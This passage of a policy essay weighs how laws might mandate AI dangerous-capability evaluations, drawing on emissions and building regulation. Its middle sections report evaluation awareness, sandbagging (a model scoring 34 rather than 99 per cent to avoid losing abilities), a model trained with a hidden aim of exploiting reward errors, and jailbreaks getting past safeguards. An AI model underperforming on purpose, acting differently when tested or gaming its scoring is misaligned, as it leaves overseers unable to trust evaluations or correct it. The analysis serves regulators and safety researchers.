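Testers also need many trials to measure rare events. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the data cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 attempts without a success, that rate is about 3 per cent. Testers need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to support a claim that safeguards stop 99.99 per cent of attacks.

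Those figures assume independent attempts. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of five tries at each of 20 tasks. If the model always gets the same result on a given task, the testers have only 20 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between tries at the same task, the upper limit is about 9 per cent. Testers who have seen no successes cannot estimate that correlation from their own data, so they have to assume a value or use more tasks. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, as one would expect once the number of tasks becomes the main constraint.

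### Models that recognise a test

The errors described so far would occur even if a model behaved the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that developers may increasingly have to consider model capabilities that undermine the reliability of assessments. The main one is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A related concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

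Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model would identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document published with the model in September 2025, reports that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, the model remarked without being asked that it might be in a test.

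How much test awareness distorts the results depends on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one. The true rate of bad behaviour is then about 1.15 times the measured rate if the model suspects a test 13 per cent of the time, and five times the measured rate if it does so 80 per cent of the time. The share of transcripts in which the model remarks on being tested is only a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

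System cards describe several ways developers deal with models that notice they are being tested. Developers count how often the model remarks on being tested, make the tests more realistic, or suppress the internal signals associated with artificial situations and run the test again. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Sonnet 4.5, it found somewhat more misbehaviour in some tests. Sometimes evaluators decline to draw a conclusion. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment after preliminary testing because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been weak evidence. A law that requires an evaluation before release would have to provide for cases where the evaluator reaches no conclusion.

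The evidence for deliberate underperformance comes mostly from artificial set-ups. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 per cent on arithmetic problems when it had reason to do well, and 34 per cent when it had reason to expect that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. This shows that a model could underperform in that situation, but not how often models do so in real evaluations.

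*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why the problem is worse for some risks than for others. When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators can give themselves advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, an ordinary user probably can't either. When the concern is what a model might do on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they need to find the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim to have found it. They propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development stop where the defence is inadequate.

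### The Volkswagen comparison

Emissions regulators have dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to detect the official laboratory test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable instruments on board, which showed two Volkswagen models emitting roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit.

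The EU had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required them for new types of car. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 mg of NOx per kilometre. On the road, cars could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 mg, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. The EU later reduced the allowance in steps to 1.1 times, or 88 mg.

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a wider problem. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that modern diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Part of that gap arose without test-detecting software, because the laboratory test was public and always the same, so engineers could tune a car to do well in it. Training a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark has a similar effect, even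 if nobody intends to cheat.

The comparison fails on who is responsible. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, and investigators could find and read it. Evaluation awareness can emerge in training without anyone asking for it, and no line of code contains it. Penalties for cheating would deter a company from building in such behaviour, but would do less about behaviour the company did not plan and may not know about.

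On-road emissions testing is only a partial model for AI evaluation. A portable instrument measures the same gas on the road as in the laboratory, and every journey produces some. Developers can similarly monitor a model in ordinary use, which would show whether it flatters, deceives or ignores instructions more than it did in tests. But most users never ask for help with a weapon, so ordinary use gives little information about whether the model could provide it, and monitoring might reveal that ability only after an attack.

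### Calibrating the evaluators

The closest AI equivalent to the reference gases used to check a chimney instrument is a model in which someone has planted a known property. The evaluators are not told what the property is, and they are scored on whether they find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes such an exercise, which Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told the aim, and three of them found it. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internal workings and training data. One exercise with four teams cannot establish a detection rate, but the result suggests that a calibration would hold only for the kind of access the evaluator had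 at the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a harder exercise with worse results. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This result is useful for calibration because it shows how a detection method produces false alarms as well as misses.

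To certify an evaluator in this way, a regulator would need many planted models. An evaluator that found the property in all of ten models could still have a true miss rate as high as 26 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 100 attempts. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent would take 59 models with no misses, and measuring false alarms would also take a set of clean models. The regulator would have to keep the models secret and replace them as evaluators learned what planted properties look like.

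The exercise has another limit, which using more models would not remove. A planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident, and nobody knows which, whereas nitrogen monoxide is the same substance in a calibration bottle and in a chimney. The exercise therefore tests the evaluators' skill but does not provide a way to correct their results on a real model, as the calibration line under EN 14181 does for an instrument's readings.

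### What a fixed procedure would improve and make worse

A common procedure would do the most to reduce accidental differences between laboratories. Shared scoring software and agreed token limits would have prevented the six-point gap between the three institutes on a school mathematics test. If companies had to report the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring method, outsiders could compare their results. A minimum number of tasks would prevent a developer from presenting a small study in which the model failed every task as evidence of safety. None of these measures requires agreement on what level of danger is acceptable.

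But a procedure that also fixed the questions would make them unreliable sooner. Once a law depended on a particular set, every developer would have a reason to train on similar material, and copies would end up in training data. Models would also see more descriptions of the test and might recognise it more easily. A fixed budget or set of tools would understate the capabilities of later models. Shared software can also hide errors. The three institutes found the scoring fault because their results disagreed. If all of them had used the faulty code, they would have agreed on a figure that was too low.

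Europe's on-road emission tests leave some conditions open so that a manufacturer cannot tune an engine to a single known sequence. The rules specify the instruments, the calculations and the permitted ranges of speed, temperature and altitude, but they don't set one exact route for every car. An AI procedure could fix the scoring, the records and a rule for when testers may stop increasing the budget, and draw the tasks from a private collection that changes each time. Scores from different draws would be harder to compare, so evaluators would have to measure how much the difficulty varied between draws.

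## Whether a mandate should prescribe evaluation methods or results

The general case for rules that prescribe results relies heavily on pollution control. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) uses an emissions limit as the standard example of a rule that lets firms innovate and find the cheapest way to comply. The same reasoning can support a law that sets how good AI developers' evaluations must be and lets them choose the method.

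A law that names a particular test will probably still name it after evaluators have found a better one. If the law instead required any test able to detect a given ability, evaluators could change the tools, tasks and token budget without the law having to change. Developers would also have a reason to look for cheaper or more sensitive tests, which they lack if the regulator accepts only the official one. Responsibility would be clearer too, because a developer that missed a dangerous ability could not defend itself by showing it had followed the official procedure.

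There is little evidence that rules that prescribe results work better in practice than other kinds. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), reporting on a workshop of American officials and researchers in *Performance-Based Regulation*, searched for systematic studies comparing them and found none. In 2017 Coglianese still described the superiority of rules that prescribe results as largely theoretical.

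Many participants at the workshop agreed that result rules work well when a regulator can measure and verify actual performance, as with continuous monitoring of a chimney. For rare catastrophes, the regulator has to rely on predictions. Dangerous-capability evaluations also mostly rely on prediction, since they use a model's performance on test tasks to estimate what people could do with it later. One participant feared that result rules based on predictions would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its data in whatever way makes its own proposal look safe. A developer eager to release a model has little reason to try a harder test after getting a reassuringly low score.

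A result rule can also fail by measuring only one thing. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, but many adults also struggled with them and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. An AI law that limited harmful answers but not needless refusals would have a similar flaw. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, does not reject result rules but wants regulators to scrutinise how they would enforce each alternative.

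### The case for prescribing methods

If every developer ran the same tasks with the same budget, a regulator could compare their models. It could also check compliance from the test logs without judging whether each company's method was good enough. Schuett and colleagues, who favour general principles for now, accept that specific rules are usually easier to verify and cheaper to enforce. Participants at the American workshop pointed out that small companies may also prefer to be told exactly what to do, rather than pay to find out how to reach a required result.

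A rule that prescribes methods also avoids making a model's release depend on a score that nobody can yet validate. A legislature could require a trial with novices and publish the result without deciding that a ten-point rise in their success rate makes a model dangerous. Article 55 of the AI Act takes this approach on paper, and Taylor's call for public, standardised testing tools is consistent with it.

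Coglianese and colleagues suggest that regulators might prefer prescribed designs where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work. AI evaluation meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Evaluators know how to keep complete logs, check their scoring software and report the number of attempts, but not how to elicit everything a model can do. Several workshop participants warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" for uncertainty, because nobody may have examined what level of performance it delivers.

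### Management duties first, firmer rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers applied these principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The rules would become more specific as best practices emerged.

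They apply this to evaluations at every level, from legislation down to voluntary standards. A law might specify which types of capability to test, require independent evaluators and require that release decisions take the results into account, but it would not prescribe a detailed testing regime. They reason that companies have better access to technical talent and know which techniques work on their own models. The best way to elicit one model's abilities may not suit another.

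They treat some other duties differently. Legislators could already specify what information developers must report, and standards bodies could set objectives for safeguards, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks. Their approach therefore allows a mandate to prescribe results for safeguards while the rules on evaluation remain general.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be preferable if these are wrong. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Expertise has become less limited since 2024, at least in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has led detailed work on elicitation. Another assumption is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so the plan needs close oversight to work. Schuett and colleagues suggest stationing some regulators permanently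 in developers' offices. California's SB 53 imposes similar management duties with much less oversight.

The plan also contains no test for deciding when specific rules should replace general principles. Regulation sometimes moves in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island.

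Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should focus more on a developer's procedures and activities than on individual models, because experts disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, never appear in a model's test results. This is a good reason to have management rules as well as evaluations, but not a reason to drop evaluations, because a company with excellent procedures may still build a dangerous model.

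### Making developers justify their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the burden of proof on developers. Under their "declare and justify" proposal, each developer would defend the assumptions behind its evaluations, and third-party experts would review that defence.

"Declare and Justify" identifies three main assumptions behind evaluations of an existing model. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, and they must have elicited its abilities adequately. The test tasks must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails them is unable to do the dangerous thing. For example, a model's failure to write a new hacking program is reassuring only if an attacker needs a new program. If the model could break in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, failing the test would prove very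 little.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does and that the gap will be long enough for evaluators to notice them.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers cannot yet justify several of these assumptions for models acting on their own, but would still stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Applied strictly, that standard would halt any high-risk project that relied on evaluations to show that a model could not cause harm by itself. A legislature that did not intend a partial moratorium would have to set a lower standard of proof and decide how much doubt to tolerate.

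### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building industry is a well-known test of rules that prescribe results in general terms. A performance-based code replaced the country's prescriptive building rules on 1 January 1993 (Layton, *Regulating the Building Industry*). The government wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. Many buildings put up over the following decade let in water, and their timber frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting financial liability.

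The code stated the required performance in general terms. The government also published "acceptable solutions", simple designs that builders could use to comply. A trade article in Building Today argues that the performance requirements were sound, because no leaky building met them. The official design for exterior walls covered three types of cladding only nominally, and the drafters had assumed that architects would use their own skill for anything more complicated.

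Even if the article is right, this defence shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. An official who approves the plans for a wall has to predict whether it will keep out water for decades, and approving an AI model would also depend on a prediction. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies weak feedback as one cause of the failure. Local authorities applied the code separately, without an effective process for learning from buildings that failed. Insurers and courts also had limited ability to identify the main causes and put a price on them. Mosley (2025) adds that arbitrary time limits on owners' compensation claims weakened the industry's incentives to build well.

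Zuccollo and Hensen question whether performance-based law was to blame. Extracts from an official inquiry, published by Laxon, describe the Building Act as a product of the laissez-faire thinking of its time. The country had therefore changed its attitude to regulation as well as the type of rule, which makes the episode weak evidence against result rules in general, though stronger evidence against using them without any system for collecting reports of failures. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, another study of the case, argues that new institutions must pool knowledge where nobody can accurately measure how a novel technology will perform in use.

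Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the state laws in California and New York require reports of serious incidents. But a regulator would learn more if each report also listed the evaluations the model underwent before release and explained why they missed the problem.

### The Clean Air Act's fallback

The US Clean Air Act normally calls for emission limits on new industrial sources of pollution (section 111) and on hazardous pollutants (section 112). If a numerical limit is not feasible, subsection (h) of each section allows the Environmental Protection Agency to set a design, equipment, work practice or operational standard instead. PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare* summarises this rule for section 111.

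The Act defines "not feasible" narrowly. The term applies only if the pollutant cannot pass through a chimney or similar outlet, or if technological or economic limits make it impracticable to measure emissions from that class of source. For example, dust from demolishing a building that contains asbestos has no chimney to pass through, so the rules require workers to wet the material to keep the dust down.

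The agency cannot choose this option merely because it is convenient. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal appeals court struck down the standards for brick and ceramics kilns, some of them because they violated the Act's requirements for work-practice standards. The Act also directs the agency to return to a numerical standard once one is feasible. Schuett and colleagues' plan has no comparable provision. An AI law could add one by letting the regulator prescribe methods only for risks it cannot reliably measure, and requiring it to review every year whether that is still the case.

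The analogy is limited because wetting asbestos reduces pollution, while running an evaluation does not make a model safer. The closest AI counterpart to a work practice is a compulsory safeguard. If nobody can measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator could still require the developer to screen biology requests. Several companies similarly added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests. The Clean Air Act is therefore a better precedent for prescribing safeguards when measurement fails than for prescribing tests.

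### Four designs and one model release

A legislature could combine these ideas in many ways. The four designs below differ in what the law fixes.

| Design | Fixed by law | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test battery | Tasks, conditions and pass mark | How to build the model |
| Detection standard | How reliably a test must find a given ability | The test |
| Minimum measurement | Least acceptable testing, and a limit on what safeguards let through | Safeguards and any further tests |
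| Reviewed justification | A duty to show that the model is safe enough | Tests, safeguards and argument |

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that can write and run code. If its safeguards failed, a well-equipped criminal group could use it to break into about 30 per cent of ordinary company networks. With the smaller token budget of a typical benchmark, the model would break into only 8 per cent. The developer has trained it to refuse such work, but people who know the current jailbreaks can still get usable answers to about 5 per cent of harmful requests. These figures are invented, and nobody in the example knows them before testing begins.

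### A fixed test battery with pass marks

The law might allow the model's sale if it breaks into no more than four of 40 test networks, with one attempt at each and the typical token budget. If every network is equally difficult, this model has about a 79 per cent chance of passing. If it breaks into three, the developer may sell it, even though criminals with a larger token budget would succeed almost four times as often as under the test conditions.

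A worse model, with a 15 per cent success rate under the same conditions, would still pass by chance about one time in four. The developer bears the error when an acceptable model fails by chance, and the public bears it when a dangerous one passes. The public also bears the much larger error caused by the low token budget. The regulator chose that budget, so the developer can reasonably argue that it did everything the law required.

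A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can train its model to fail or refuse the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Secret tasks would make this harder, but the regulator would still have to amend the tasks, the budget and the pass mark as models improved. The design also depends on evidence that a particular score marks the point where a model becomes too dangerous to sell, which is the hardest evidence to obtain.

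### Free methods with a required detection performance

The law might accept any test that has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model able to break into a quarter of company networks. The developer, or an outside evaluator, would demonstrate this on models in which the regulator had planted the ability. If the test detected the ability in all 14 of 14 such models, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate was at least 80 per cent. The regulator would also need models without the ability to measure the rate of false alarms.

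Suppose the developer qualifies with a method that uses further training and large token budgets. When tested with this method, the new model breaks into 12 of the 40 networks. The developer has complied with the law and discovered the danger, but the detection standard does not prevent it from selling the model. The law would need a separate provision on what must happen after such a result.

The developer has to prove that its method is sensitive enough. The public still bears the risk from the misses that the standard allows, up to one dangerous model in five, and from any error that arises because planted abilities are easier to find than natural ones. A developer could cheat by putting more effort into the qualifying exercise than into testing its own product, so the regulator would have to compare the logs from both.

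Updating is fairly easy, because the regulator can replace planted models once they become recognisable, without changing the legal standard. But the design works only if the planted models are realistic and there are methods that can find what is in them. The British auditing exercise suggests that perhaps no method for detecting deliberate underperformance would qualify today. A trial with novices is easier to check, since a statistician can calculate in advance how many participants it needs, but that calculation covers only chance error, not whether the task resembles a real attack.

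### Minimum measurement with a free choice of safeguards

This is the closest of the four to emissions law. The regulator prescribes the minimum acceptable measurement and uses a rough capability score to decide how strict the safeguards must be, while the developer chooses the safeguards.

The rules might tell testers to keep increasing the token budget until the score levels off or they reach the amount that a well-funded criminal group could spend. If the score is still rising at that limit, the model would go into the next stricter category. In the example, the testers break into 11 of the 40 networks and the score is still rising, so the model goes into the strictest category, where the law allows the safeguards to let through at most 2 per cent of harmful requests.

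In the first test of the safeguards, specialists obtain usable answers to 10 of 200 requests, or 5 per cent, and the model fails. The developer adds a filter that screens the model's answers, and in the next test two requests get through, or 1 per cent. With so small a sample, however, the true rate could be as high as 3.1 per cent. If the law adds this uncertainty to the result, the developer still does not comply. To comply, the developer would need no successes in 200 requests, or two in somewhat more than 300. The developer improves the filter, no requests get through in the next test, and the model goes on sale.

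Under this rule, the developer bears the risk of chance error and can reduce it by running a larger test. If the regulator sets the limit or the categories badly, the public bears the consequences. A mistake in the capability score does less damage than under a fixed battery, because it only puts the model in the wrong category.

A developer could game the design by training its filter on the published attacks, so the specialists also need time to invent new ones. The developer could also make the model refuse too many requests, unless the law limited refusals as well, or sell a different configuration from the one it tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that seemingly small changes after a test, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can materially alter the risk.

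A technical body could update the attacks often while the 2 per cent limit stayed the same. But stronger attacks make the same limit stricter, so the body would have to run old and new attacks on the same safeguards to measure how much stricter. The design needs a reliable way to score attacks and a capability test good enough to sort models into broad categories, but it does not need a validated scale of danger. It offers little help where anybody can download the model and remove the safeguards, or where the concern is what the model might do without a harmful request.

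### Documented justification reviewed by a regulator

Under this design, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Both Schuett and colleagues' principles and "declare and justify" could take this form.

In the example, the developer reports that its model broke into only three of 40 networks and normally refuses to attack anything. A competent reviewer asks how the score changes with a larger token budget. The developer never tested this, so it has not justified its assumption about elicitation, and the regulator withholds approval until it has. A less experienced reviewer might accept the same document.

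Every doubt is supposed to count against the developer, but reviewers see mainly the evidence the developer has selected, and the public bears the consequences if reviewers overlook a gap. A developer could leave out unfavourable tests or submit more material than a small office can read. This design adapts quickest because reviewers can ask for new kinds of evidence in the next case without amending any rule. That flexibility also makes decisions hard to predict, and two companies with similar models might receive different answers.

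Reviewed justification does not require an agreed score, but the reviewers must be experts who are independent of the developer and have access to its models and records. It could also involve the government deeply in each company's work. At the American workshop, one participant warned that a regulator monitoring every firm's performance might end up "essentially running everything again".

### What access levels and assurance levels grade

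Two proposals from January 2026 contain numbered levels. One proposal grades the conditions under which evaluators work, and the other grades how much confidence an audit deserves, although both sets of levels could be mistaken for grades of danger.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3). At AL1, evaluators have at least 20 business days to question the model, including versions without safety training, read its reasoning and switch its filters off. They also receive basic information about it. AL2 also lets them train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to each token, and learn more about the company's own tests. AL3 gives them full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information. In the paper's interpretation,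 the levels correspond to the EU Code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Even AL1 would be an improvement in some cases, since outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The minimum-measurement design could include an access level among its prescribed conditions, much as a plant must give technicians a place to insert a probe into the chimney. If the developer in the example had used training to hide part of the model's hacking ability, only an evaluator at AL2 or above could retrain the model to recover it. Under a detection standard, evaluators would have to qualify at the same access level they would have in real evaluations.

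Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels for audits that cover a company's practices as well as its models. The cost estimates are their own and very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What an audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying one system | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
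| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to internals, documents and staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

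An audit could in principle have a high assurance level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. A legislature therefore could not use assurance levels as pass marks for models, but it could require a minimum level for the audit behind a safety case. In the example, an AAL-1 auditor would take the developer's statements about its own tests largely on trust. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of those tests and check that the audited model was the one on sale.

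Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. AAL-2 costs little compared with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate it takes to produce a frontier system. A shortage of qualified, independent auditors is probably a greater obstacle than cost for the largest companies.

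### Accepting methods that are not on the list

Any law that prescribes a minimum method will need a way to accept better ones. Coglianese and colleagues describe "equivalency clauses", which let a firm depart from a prescribed design if it shows comparable performance. The Clean Air Act has such a clause for work practices, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the alternative. In emissions law, a numerical limit makes equivalence fairly easy to check, but an AI developer would have to show that its own test finds dangerous abilities as reliably as the official one.

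Doing this statistically would take many planted models. Suppose both methods detect 90 per cent of them. The regulator would need roughly 450 planted models for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at a 5 per cent risk of error, that the new method is no more than five percentage points worse. Tolerating a ten-point difference would reduce this to about 110. Running both methods on the same models could reduce it further, but probably not to the handful that a regulator could afford to make.

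Methods are easier to compare on tests where success demonstrates the ability, such as breaking into a network. If the developer's method produces more genuine successes than the official one on the same model and the same unseen networks, it has elicited more of that model's ability. Similarly, an attack that gets more usable answers past a filter is the stronger attack on that filter. Neither result proves that the method will do as well on the next model, because different models respond to different techniques. The comparison is also uninformative when neither method finds anything, because any two tests would agree on a model that lacked the ability.

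The comparison also doesn't work for hidden aims or deliberate underperformance, where an apparent discovery may be a false alarm. For those risks, the regulator would have no simple way to approve a replacement method.

A workable clause might therefore require developers to run an unlisted method alongside the official one for several releases, on models already known to have some of the ability being tested. Emissions laboratories take similar parallel measurements when they calibrate an instrument. An outside evaluator would check that the successes were genuine, and the regulator would publish the paired results so that other developers could use the better method. Developers could use the unlisted method to find additional dangers, but they would still have to run the official test until the results justified replacing it.
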